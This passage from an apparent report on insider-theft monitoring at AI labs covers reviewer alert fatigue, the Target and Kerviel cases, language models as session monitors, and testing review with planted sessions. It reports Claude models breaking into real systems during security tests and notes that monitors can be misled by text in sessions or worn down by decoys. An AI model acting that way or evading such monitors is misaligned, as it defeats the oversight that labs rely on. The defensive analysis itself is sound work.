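Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox". As automatic filters block more attacks, people see fewer of them and become worse at catching the rest. The example lab's software has the opposite effect, because thefts are more common among the sessions it flags than among all sessions. But only about one flagged session in 1,670 is a theft, a far lower rate than any Sawyer and Hancock tested.

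Psychologists have studied the same problem in visual search, where people look for a target among similar objects. According to Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. They cite miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. (The 95% comes from undercover tests in which people were trying to get past the checkpoint, so rarity is probably only part of the explanation.)

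In one experiment, 141 students looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. Their score, the share of targets found minus the share of false alarms, averaged 56% when half the screens contained a T and 40% when one in ten did. Students who searched longer before giving up on an empty screen tended to score higher when targets were rare (a correlation of 0.79), so part of the problem seems to be that people stop looking too soon.

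Someone watching a session video at a fixed speed can't stop early in the same way. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, tested a task closer to this. Participants watched 35 discs changing colour for 15 minutes and had to press a key whenever one turned green, with each disc staying green for two seconds. They missed a larger share of the green discs when there were 10 than when there were 60.

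To test whether boredom explains why people miss rare targets, Chan and Chan ran another experiment with two kinds of target, a colour and an angle. In each session, one kind appeared 60 times and the other 10 times. People missed a larger share of whichever kind was rarer, although they were equally busy in both sessions. In a further experiment, the researchers measured alertness separately by having participants respond to flashes, and found no difference between sessions with frequent targets and sessions with rare ones. People can therefore miss rare targets even when their general alertness hasn't dropped.

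Most of the real problems a laboratory's reviewers find will probably be careless breaches, such as a password left in a notebook. Finding one every few days may keep reviewers interested, but it won't make them much better at spotting theft if session review works like Chan and Chan's task.

It is very uncertain whether these results apply to session review. The experiments used students, letters and coloured shapes, while a reviewer reading a text log can search it, go back and look things up. It is reasonable to expect reviewers to miss some misuse because it is rare, but the miss rates from these experiments can't be applied to notebook sessions.

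A lab can calculate how much a flood of false alerts would matter if it made reviewers miss more thefts. If the software flagged 90% of thefts and reviewers recognized 75% of those, the lab would catch about 68% of all thefts. It would catch 45% if the rarity of real thefts among the alerts cut the reviewers' rate to 50%.

### Remedies that failed, and one that worked

Peltier and Becker list a discouraging number of attempts to help people find rare targets:

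| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Two people searching together | No improvement |
| Forcing people to answer more slowly | No improvement |
| Mixing in other, more frequent targets | No improvement |
| Showing half the objects first and the rest a second later | No improvement |
| Letting people correct a hasty key press | One team found that it removed the problem, but others could not reproduce this |
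| Falsely telling people that they had missed targets | More targets found, but more false alarms |
| Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback | More targets found, but more false alarms |

Forcing people to slow down did not help, even though people who chose to search longer did better. A rule that reviewers must spend at least twenty minutes on each session may therefore achieve little by itself. Searching in pairs also failed, which is a warning for labs that would rely on a second reviewer, although two reviewers who judge a session separately might do better than two who search together.

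The bursts made people readier to say they had found something, but didn't improve their ability to tell targets from other objects. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, separates these two effects. Suppose a reviewer could score how suspicious each session seems to her. Harmless sessions average 0 and thefts average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She escalates any session that scores above a cut-off she chooses, perhaps without realising it.

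| Cut-off | Thefts escalated | Harmless sessions escalated | Harmless escalations a year, from 1,500 alerts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 34 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 238 |

Her ability is the same in both rows. A year without a theft may raise her cut-off from 1 to 2, and a short run of practice cases with feedback may lower it again. A lower cut-off causes more false alarms, which mean longer queues at an airport and frightened patients in radiology. At the example lab, they would mean about four more escalations a week. That seems reasonable for catching 84% of flagged thefts instead of half, provided that a second check is quick and discreet.

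The alerts people see in training may have a similar influence. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which one group trained on alerts that were real 52% of the time, and another on alerts that were real 12% of the time. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained with more real threats caught more threats and also raised fewer false alarms, so in this case they did seem to have learned to tell real threats from false ones. New reviewers should probably not begin on an ordinary week's queue, where they would learn only what harmless sessions look like.

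A lab could also choose reviewers who are good at finding rare targets. In one study that Peltier and Becker cite, three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In Peltier and Becker's own data, performance with frequent targets predicted performance with rare ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. A lab could therefore test candidates on a few dozen recordings, half of them containing staged misuse. Testing someone on targets as rare as cancers in screening would take several thousand images. Introversion also predicted success, but far too weakly to justify hiring people for it.

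### Attention during a shift

Research on fading attention began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who started to miss submarines after about half an hour. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having people watch a clock hand that occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes.

Rare targets make the decline worse. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, had people watch dots moving across a screen and press a button when one left its path and threatened a collision. When half the relevant dots did so, people missed 29% of them in the first two minutes, then improved until they were missing about 17%. When only 6% did so, misses began at 40% and rose to as much as 76% by the end of about half an hour.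 (The 76% is shaky because each two-minute block contained only two targets.)

Tiredness alone can't explain those results, since people doing the same task for just as long got better when targets were frequent. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some think sustained attention uses up mental resources, while others think people get bored and their minds wander.

There is little evidence on security work itself. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three laboratory tasks designed to imitate it, all belonging to the US Air Force. It reports that even a trained and motivated analyst can begin to get worse at identifying threats in under 20 minutes.

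That result comes from a very simple task in which twenty military and civilian network defenders memorised three suspicious network addresses, watched for them in a stream of text, and also watched for a graph to cross a red line. Guidetti and colleagues doubt that the task represents real network defence. They also point out that each trial lasted 40 minutes, whereas active-duty defenders in another study worked ten and a half hours a day with very few breaks.

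Session review resembles these tasks only if someone watches live or plays a video straight through. Someone reading a log can take a break and return to the same evidence. If two reviewers share the example lab's thirty flagged sessions, each has about three hours of playback a day, which they could split into short turns. Fading attention is therefore probably the easiest of the four effects to control.

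Guidetti and colleagues also describe attackers who flood a network with harmless events to wear down its defenders. An employee could do something similar with much less effort. If a researcher makes an approved but odd-looking copy every week, reviewers will get used to clearing her alerts, and they may clear one caused by real misuse.

### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Experiments on attention count a target as either found or missed, but a session reviewer may see the copy and still misjudge why the researcher made it.

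The study by Moosmann and colleagues is the best evidence on that problem. It gave 12 analysts 30 minutes to judge six cases. Their verdicts were correct 83% of the time, but their explanations were correct only 39% of the time. Only two of the six cases were real threats, so an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%, which makes 83% less impressive. On the two real threats, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 verdicts.

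Analysts could explain their verdicts much better in some cases than in others. One case involved ordinary traffic that a firewall rule for developers allowed. Eleven analysts correctly called it harmless, but only one gave the right reason, and some admitted that it just felt normal. In another case, a scheduled security scan had set off the alerts. All 12 analysts got the verdict right, and eight could explain it because the SOC's equipment database identified the machine as a scanner.

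Neither expertise nor confidence predicted how well analysts explained the cases. Moosmann and colleagues infer that analysts work largely from intuition and experience, though they allow that some may have reasoned well but written up their reasoning poorly.

The study is useful for showing how experienced people judge alerts when they have a few minutes for each. It does not show that a flood of alerts caused these results, because it had no comparison group with fewer alerts. It also does not test what happens when real cases are rare, since a third of its cases were real.

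A correct hunch may be enough for many security alerts, because an attack often leaves technical traces that harmless traffic does not. Hunches are much less useful for judging intent, because a theft and an approved copy can look the same in a recording. A reviewer who clears a session because it feels normal may miss a theft, since a thief would take care to make the session look normal.

Wrong reasons can also hurt innocent people. If a reviewer escalates a session because it "looks suspicious", the researcher can't easily answer the accusation, and a second reviewer can't check it.

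Analysts explained the scheduled scan well because somebody had recorded the relevant fact where they could find it. A lab could require analysts to cite such a fact in every verdict, for example the approval that covers the copy or the project that owns the destination, and not accept "normal research activity" as an explanation.

### The Target breach

In 2013, thieves stole payment card details and personal information from as many as 110 million customers of the American retailer Target. Commentators often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs what happened, largely from press reports and outside analyses.

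On 30 November, the thieves installed a program to send out the stolen data, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. Each time, FireEye's security software raised an urgent alert. Antivirus software from a different company flagged the same server at about the same time. Target's security team didn't react, and the company learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

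Fading attention is a poor explanation, because the warnings came on several days and from two products. The other three effects are possible. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff suggest that analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. But they don't say how often it did, so we can't conclude from this case that there were too many alerts to read.

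FireEye's software could have deleted the malicious program automatically, but Target had turned that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) cites experts who said that most customers did the same because the software sometimes blocked legitimate email and web traffic. The setting suggests that Target did not trust the software to act alone, which was probably sensible, but it doesn't show that an analyst dismissed these particular alerts.

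Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told senators the company was asking "hard questions regarding the judgments that were made at that time". His wording suggests that somebody had looked at the warnings and made a decision. If so, a shallow check would explain the failure better than an unread queue, but the public evidence isn't good enough to settle which happened.

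### The alerts about Jérôme Kerviel

The case of Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, is far better documented. He made enormous unauthorised bets on stock markets and hid them with fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out the risk. The bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed his positions in January 2008.

The bank's internal inspectors later went through staff emails and listed every alert about his trades. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008) counts 39 that were directly linked to the fraud, 25 indirectly linked and 10 with no established link. Those 74 alerts averaged less than one a week over more than a year and a half, and they were spread across several departments.

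Few of the alerts about him were false, since 86% had some connection to the fraud. But the inspectors compiled the list with hindsight, and they don't say how many alerts about other traders the same staff had to handle.

Staff asked Kerviel about alerts that look hard to ignore. One was for a trade due to mature on a Saturday. Another was for a trade with a face value of €7 billion and a fictitious counterparty, meaning that nobody was on the other side of the deal. Kerviel gave false explanations, or cancelled or changed the trades so that the anomalies disappeared. On seven occasions he supplied forged emails. He also varied the fictitious trades so that he would not have to deal with the same people too often.

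For one group of alerts after another, the inspectors found that staff followed the procedures but didn't check whether what Kerviel said was true. The procedures didn't require them to. When staff put a question to Kerviel's trading assistant in July 2007, the assistant passed on Kerviel's explanation. The inspectors found signs, though not proof, that the assistant was in on the fraud.

Transaction volume did play some part. It doubled in a year, and the department that recorded and checked trades was chronically short of staff. That probably discouraged people from doing more than the procedures required. But shallow checking was the more basic fault, because extra staff following the same procedures would have asked Kerviel the same questions and accepted the same answers.

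Learned distrust of alerts also seems to have mattered in one department. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) lists 24 alerts from the team that monitored market risk. The team attributed them to recurring problems with how the computer systems recorded trades. It told Kerviel and his managers when he had exceeded a limit, then checked only that the figure came back down.

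The bank had an interest in concluding that Kerviel's managers knew nothing. Kerviel always said they knew, and Mediapart describes a report that found their ignorance "barely plausible" given the number of alerts in 2007. If they did know, better attention from the people handling the alerts would not have been enough unless the managers also acted on what they knew. The dated emails are stronger evidence of what the control staff did than of what the managers knew.

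The discovery of the fraud also points to shallow checking. In January 2008, eight of Kerviel's trades with one bank sharply increased the capital that Société Générale had to hold against risk, and accounting staff asked him why. One of them later described his own email about it as "an excess of zealousness", since another department had already checked the trades. Kerviel then named a different bank and produced a forged confirmation from it. This time his questioners kept going, and a manager who personally knew someone at the second bank suggested phoning him that Saturday. The call revealed that the trade did not exist.

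Several people had already asked Kerviel good questions, but the call went to someone who had no part in his explanation. At the example lab, a reviewer looking into the copied checkpoint could likewise ask whoever runs the destination storage what the copy is for, before asking the researcher or her closest colleague.

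## Can language models read the sessions instead of people?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, read logs far faster than people and don't get tired. The example lab could have one read all 3,000 of its weekly sessions. But a model can still miss a theft, and people may then believe the session was harmless.

### From recording to verdict

When a session is recorded as text, software sends the model the commands, their output and instructions on what to look for. The model returns a summary, a risk rating and pointers to the important moments. For the researcher who saved a modified checkpoint to another storage location, it might describe the session in two sentences, rate it as medium risk and point to the last cell. A reviewer can then open that cell without reading the rest.

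Video takes more steps to process. Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording* describes a product that takes frames from the video at a rate the customer chooses and sends them to a model in batches. The customer also sets how much of the picture must change before a frame counts as different. The resulting report contains a summary, clickable timestamps and statistics on the sensitive data that appeared on screen.

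This product helps with reading a session, but a person still has to select the recordings and click "Analyze". Its documentation gives no accuracy figures, and the terms disclaim any warranty that the output is accurate.

The default settings also suit an office better than an AI laboratory. Source code is a standard category of sensitive data, and researchers have it on screen most of the day. A copy command may be visible for only a second or two and fall between two sampled frames. Sessions shorter than 15 minutes get only a basic summary, though copying a file may take less time. A lab that has a text log should give it to the model, because the log will contain the command however briefly it was on screen.

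### How accurate are models on security alerts?

Most published tests use security alerts, which are much narrower than an hour of research. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an investigation agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as searching logs or running commands. The researchers replayed attacks in cloud systems set up for the test and added harmless activity that looked suspicious enough to raise an alert. The agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the 319 harmless cases.

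The paper puts experienced analysts at 85–90% and 70–80% on the same two measures. It attributes those ranges to "SOC operational data" without citing a source, and they do not come from people judging the same 794 cases. They are too weak to show that the agent beats human analysts.

The two error rates are still useful for seeing where a model might fit at the example lab, whose rules flag 90% of thefts and 1% of harmless sessions:

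| Who reads what | Harmless sessions reaching people, a year | A week | Share of thefts reaching people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People read everything the rules flag | 1,500 | 30 | 90% |
| A model reads what the rules flag, and people read what it passes on | 399 | 8 | 87% |
| A model reads every session, and people read what it passes on | 39,900 | 798 | 97% |

Putting the model after the rules cuts the reviewers' work by almost three quarters, from thirty sessions a week to eight, but loses about three thefts in a hundred. If reviewers previously recognised 75% of the thefts they saw, they would now have to recognise just over 77% to catch as many. That seems achievable with fewer sessions to watch.

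Having the model read every session catches more thefts but flags more sessions than the reviewers can handle. The 39,900 figure is certainly too high, because Begimher and colleagues built their harmless cases to resemble attacks, and most notebook sessions don't. But to keep the queue at thirty a week, the model would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of ordinary sessions.

Gaps in the logs also limit the model. The Amazon agent dismissed 83% of harmless cases about misconfigured systems but only 48% of those about malicious files, because its logs did not show what happened inside each machine. A notebook log that leaves out the results of each cell would cause similar trouble. On the real attacks, the agent found 42% of the evidence beyond the alert itself that experts expected it to find. It often reached the right verdict on partial evidence, like the SOC analysts who judged alerts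 correctly but couldn't explain them.

Dividing the work among several agents may help. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) used real alert investigations to compare a group of specialised agents with a single agent that had the same tools. The false positive rate was 14.2% for the group and 24.9% for the single agent, but the group typically took about two and a half minutes per alert, compared with 45 seconds for the single agent. However, they describe calculating the false positive rate from the alerts that a system labelled harmless, which is not the usual definition, so the rate can't go into the lab's table.

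Microsoft's paper *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent in live use that starts from incidents other tools have raised and looks for malicious activity those tools missed. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct.

Much of the difference between the agent's 80% precision and the example lab's 0.06% probably arises because the agent reviews incidents that Microsoft's software has already given priority. Real attacks are far more common among those incidents than among ordinary work sessions. The organisations that graded alerts may also be unusual, since they are only a few of the tens of thousands that have the agent.

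Customers can't grade an alert that the agent failed to raise, so Freitas and Gharib measured misses by removing the alerts for one phase of each attack in ten complex incidents and checking whether the agent could find the hidden activity. It found about two thirds of it. In another comparison, a model judged each line of the record separately instead of planning an investigation, and the F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.52. This suggests that a lab should have a model investigate the whole session, not just score each command.

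In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) tested a task closer to session review. They gave models half an hour of web server logs and an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". The models chose which searches to run, summarised what they found and returned a verdict, which could be "uncertain". They were significantly more accurate with the searches than without them. But the test used only two half-hours of logs, one with an attack and one without, so repeated runs mainly show how consistent the models are. The attacker was also an outsider trying to break in, not someone who already had privileged access.

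Several of these tests used models that are now well behind the best. Eilertsen and colleagues chose small, cheap ones, and Microsoft's customers graded alerts written with GPT-4.1. In the test on ten incidents, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 raised the average F1 score from 0.65 to 0.78. A lab using a current model should see fewer errors than these studies did, at least when the log contains the evidence.

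### What laboratories have had models read

AI laboratories already use models to read very large numbers of internal sessions, though most of the published figures are for AI agents' sessions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described in its February 2026 risk report how it monitors its staff's use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code.

For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, and each time also read the agent's other actions in that session. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second model filtered out common kinds of false positive, and a tool summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one for every 500 flags. By August the number of sessions passed to people had risen to about 50 a week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's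 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In Anthropic's tests, the supervising model caught 91% of 187 artificial sessions containing subtle attacks, and all five real sessions that staff had edited to include harmful actions. The edited sessions are closer to what the example lab needs than any test on alerts, because they began as recordings of ordinary work. But a model that catches only 60% of such sessions would still catch all five about 8% of the time.

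Anthropic had not tested the filter that discards false positives, so the 91% does not cover the whole process. The filter could still discard a real theft that the supervising model had flagged.

Checking only some actions can also miss harm near the end of a session. Suppose the software picks one action in ten at random, and the model reads everything up to that point. If an agent does something harmful and then takes 20 more actions, there is an 89% chance that at least one check covers it. If the harmful action comes last, the chance is only 10%. The researcher in the running example saved her copy in the last cell, so a lab should have the model read each session again after it ends.

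After discovering that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million old transcripts. A first scan selected the 9.2 million, about 2%, that contained simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious.

An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Staff had used an AI agent to find transcripts that might involve internet access, and the agent overlooked a whole set of them. A better reader would not have helped, because those transcripts were never included in the search.

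The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting disabled both the filters and the logging of flagged messages for about 50,000 people working for outside vendors. Anthropic later had a model read every message that people sent in roughly 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

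The company could review 133 million exchanges only because it had kept the transcripts, and no group of human reviewers could have read that many. The task was also easier than looking for theft, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon usually has to ask for it, while someone stealing a model can use the same commands as his colleagues.

OpenAI monitors its long-running agents across the whole session, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome the user would never have approved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using new safeguards in a rerun of a small set of tasks on which a model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The document does not report how many sessions were read or flagged.

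When OpenAI's monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and prompt the user to look more closely and decide whether the agent may continue. This works when the agent is the suspect. If a lab monitors its researchers' own sessions, the alert must go to someone else, because the user may be the one misusing access.

### The same mistake in every session

One model with one set of instructions may miss the same thing in all 150,000 sessions in the year, whereas two human reviewers usually miss different things.

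If a language model never recognises one method of theft, a thief can use that method repeatedly without being caught. A human reviewer may also misread a method every time, but the lab can give the next session to a different person.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and models from one developer may well share weaknesses. In the process that Anthropic described in February, every model was a version of Claude, and the filter and the summarising tool both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A lab that doesn't want to send recordings of its unreleased work to a competitor's model could run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

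Ordinary faults in the software around a model can do as much damage as the model's errors of judgement. According to ai.rud.is, a setting that disabled the logging of contractors' messages went unnoticed for eleven months. During that time, reviewers could not have told from the lack of flags whether any misuse had occurred.

Text inside a session may also mislead the model that reads it.

One advantage of uniform mistakes is that a lab can correct them everywhere at once. If the model has been misreading a certain kind of copy, an engineer can change the instructions and have the model reread every stored session. People would need another 150,000 hours to review a year of recordings again.

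### Reasons that are not in the recording

Better models will make fewer errors when reading sessions, but they can't use the reason for an action if nobody recorded it. Freitas and Gharib traced many of their agent's false positives to harmless administrative work that resembled an attack.

A customer can give Citrix's software a description of the user's job and daily tasks, which should stop it from flagging an engineer for writing code. A description such as "copies checkpoints between clusters" would make the model more accurate on most days, but it would fit an engineer who was stealing checkpoints equally well.

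A lab would do better to let the model search the records that might explain this copy, such as approved requests, the register of storage locations and the project's experiment plans. Unlike the hospital software, which looked for chains of database entries, a language model can read a plan written in ordinary sentences and compare it with the code in the notebook. It could also do the slowest part of a reviewer's work before she opens the case.

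The model may accept any explanation that sounds right. Staff at Société Générale accepted plausible explanations from Jérôme Kerviel for more than a year, and a model that only compares documents could make the same mistake. It should therefore be instructed to rely on other people's records over the researcher's own. When the records conflict or contain nothing relevant, the model should return "cannot tell" and leave the question to a person.

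### Do people check the verdict?

If a model reads the sessions, the reviewer's job becomes deciding whether the model is right. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) shows why this saves so much time and how it can go wrong. It reports a trial of an agent that triages phishing emails, which are deceptive emails an attacker sends to get a password or to have someone open a malicious file. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

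The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group worked without the AI agent. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third group's emails were also sorted this way, but the analysts didn't know that an AI agent had set the order.

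Bono calculated that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. This assumes that analysts read only the emails the agent flags as malicious, and that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in the trial's collection. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the other emails, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. If a fifth of emails were malicious, and the agent caught 80% of them and was right in 80% of its warnings, the gain would be 3.1 times.

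To see whether analysts would notice a mistake, Bono planted some false verdicts:

| The agent's planted mistake | Analysts who saw the verdict and got it wrong | Analysts without the agent who got the same emails wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Called a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |

Analysts were much too ready to believe the agent when it called an email safe. Its wrong "not malicious" verdicts made them miss nearly three times as many malicious emails, even though Bono had told them that about 5% of those verdicts were wrong. They did not simply accept its warnings, since the small difference in the second row could easily be chance.

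Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared, because they will mostly agree with it anyway. That is reasonable for a company with hundreds of reported emails a week and only a moderate loss from missing one. For a lab that could lose an unreleased model in one session, the same numbers instead support having reviewers read some of the cleared sessions without seeing the language model's verdict, since the analysts who saw no verdict missed only 17% of the planted cases.

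Anthropic has seen a similar lack of caution among its own staff. Claude Code usually asks the user before running a command that is not on an approved list. The February report describes this check as weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because users almost never see a malicious one. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

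People can make the opposite mistake too. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so some faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

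Software may also reduce blind agreement by pointing to evidence without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information about a network event to examine and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack, but does not recommend an answer. With its help, 13 people who were not security analysts classified events 21.1% more accurately and in 24% less time.

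That study was small, and beginners have more to gain from hints than experienced reviewers do. The assistant also wasn't a language model; it had learned to choose information by imitating simulated analysts. Still, a lab could easily copy the format. A language model could tell a reviewer, "The last cell saved 140 gigabytes outside the project's folder, and no approval mentions that location," which gives her two facts to check rather than just an opinion such as "low risk."

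At the example lab, people could stop watching most recordings from beginning to end. They would open the eight or so sessions a week that the model passed to them, compare its summary with the original commands, and ask about any copy that the records didn't explain. They would also need to read some of the cleared sessions in full with the model's verdict hidden, and the work of reviewing those would hardly change.

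## How can a laboratory tell whether its review works?

Suppose the example lab's reviewers read in full 300 sessions chosen at random from those the software did not flag, and find no misuse. Up to 1% of unflagged sessions, or about 1,500 a year, could still contain misuse.

### When reviewers find nothing

The 1% comes from the rule of three, a shortcut for estimating the risk of something that has not happened yet. If a share *p* of sessions contain misuse, the chance that *n* random sessions contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 300 clean sessions the lab can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/300, or 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to doctors in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) because some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

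The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise all the misuse they see. If they recognise 80% of it, the upper limit rises to 1.25%, or 1,875 sessions a year. Reviewers who recognised no misuse at all would also report 300 clean sessions.

Reading more sessions lowers the upper limit on the rate of bad sessions, but slowly. At 60 a week, the lab would read about 3,000 in a year, and if all were clean, the limit would fall to 0.1%, or 150 sessions a year. Confirming a rate as low as 0.01%, the 15 bad sessions a year assumed earlier, would take 30,000 clean sessions, or ten years at that pace. A sample of unflagged sessions can therefore reveal a common problem, such as researchers routinely copying checkpoints to personal storage, but it can't rule out rare thefts.

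A small sample is enough when the software misses a lot. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US agency that combats money laundering, describes such a test at U.S. Bank. The bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring software raised, and staff investigated a sample of the cases just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that about half of the cases sampled over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off, but the bank ended the testing instead, because the results showed that it was failing to deal with an ongoing problem. It kept the caps, which allowed it to employ fewer investigators.

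That half applies only to cases near the cut-off, where missed problems are most likely. A lab should sample those cases, but it also needs to sample sessions with very low scores, because a thief who knows the rules will try to score low.

### Planting sessions with a known answer

Airports test their X-ray screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it had planted an item. It also records the planted items she misses. At the airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, the system planted items in 2.9% of images.

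The example lab could do something similar by copying a real recording, changing the destination in its last cell and adding it to the review queue. One planted session a week among thirty flagged ones would be about the same share as at the airport. Suppose that after a year the reviewers have found 40 of the 50. Their estimated sensitivity is 80%, but 50 sessions is a small sample. A standard formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

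(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted sessions (*p* = 0.8, *n* = 50), the 95% confidence interval (*z* = 1.96) for their detection rate runs from about 67% to 89%. The lab therefore can't tell whether they miss one planted session in three or one in nine. If they found 200 of 250, the interval would narrow to about 75% to 84%, but planting that many sessions at one a week would take about five years.

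Sessions added to the queue test only the reviewers. To test the software as well, a volunteer could copy a dummy file the size of a model to a forbidden location, and the lab could see whether anyone responds. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe a similar test at the forensic laboratory in Houston, where the quality team prepares samples that look like real casework and submits them through the normal process.

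Reviewers can know that the lab plants test sessions, but they shouldn't know which ones. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which may inflate their accuracy. Somebody outside the review team must keep the list of planted sessions and be able to step in before anyone suspends a colleague's access over a staged theft.

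Feedback can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no image was planted. A lab reviewer who escalates a session and learns that it isn't a test should become more worried about it.

### Why planted cases may be too easy

Over four years, 728 screeners at that airport responded to almost 1.2 million planted images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who did better on planted images also did better on 1,184 covert tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted ones.

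The odds of finding an item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest, so a lab that reports 80% sensitivity should also report how hard its planted sessions were.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the image had a visible fault, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would hide a weapon where it appeared, as with a gun on top of a small purse.

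The type of bag affected detection more than the faults did. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a follow-up with 83 other screeners, estimated that the faults raised detection by only about one percentage point. Leaving out images of simple bags lowered detection by about ten points, and a real attacker would probably choose a complicated bag.

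A lab could easily make the same mistake by planting a theft in a notebook with ten short cells. It would learn more by hiding the unauthorized copy in a long, untidy session that already contains several approved copies. Even then, staff can plant only the kinds of theft they have thought of, so the review's true sensitivity is probably lower than measured.

A laboratory can also learn little about individual reviewers from planted sessions. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners required about 100 planted images per screener, and a precise one about 480. If two reviewers split the lab's 50 planted sessions a year, each gets 25, which is far too few to decide who needs retraining.

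The lab can still learn from each miss. In *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) distinguish between misses where the searcher never looks at the target and those where she looks at it but doesn't recognise it. In one study they review, practice made people better at recognising targets but no more likely to look at them. A lab can check whether its reviewer opened the cell that contained the copy. If she didn't, the lab should probably improve how its software points to important moments before giving her more training.

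### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict

Planted sessions have known answers, but they are artificial. In a blind second review, another person examines a real recording without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. The second reviewer should receive both cleared and escalated sessions, or she could guess the verdict simply from being sent the recording.

Suppose reviewers A and B separately judge the same 200 flagged sessions:

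| | B escalates | B clears |
|---|---:|---:|
| A escalates | 4 | 6 |
| A clears | 6 | 184 |

They agree on 188 sessions, or 94%. But each clears 95% of sessions, so they would agree about 90.5% of the time even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By comparison, Ndichu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for the first round of choosing papers for their survey.

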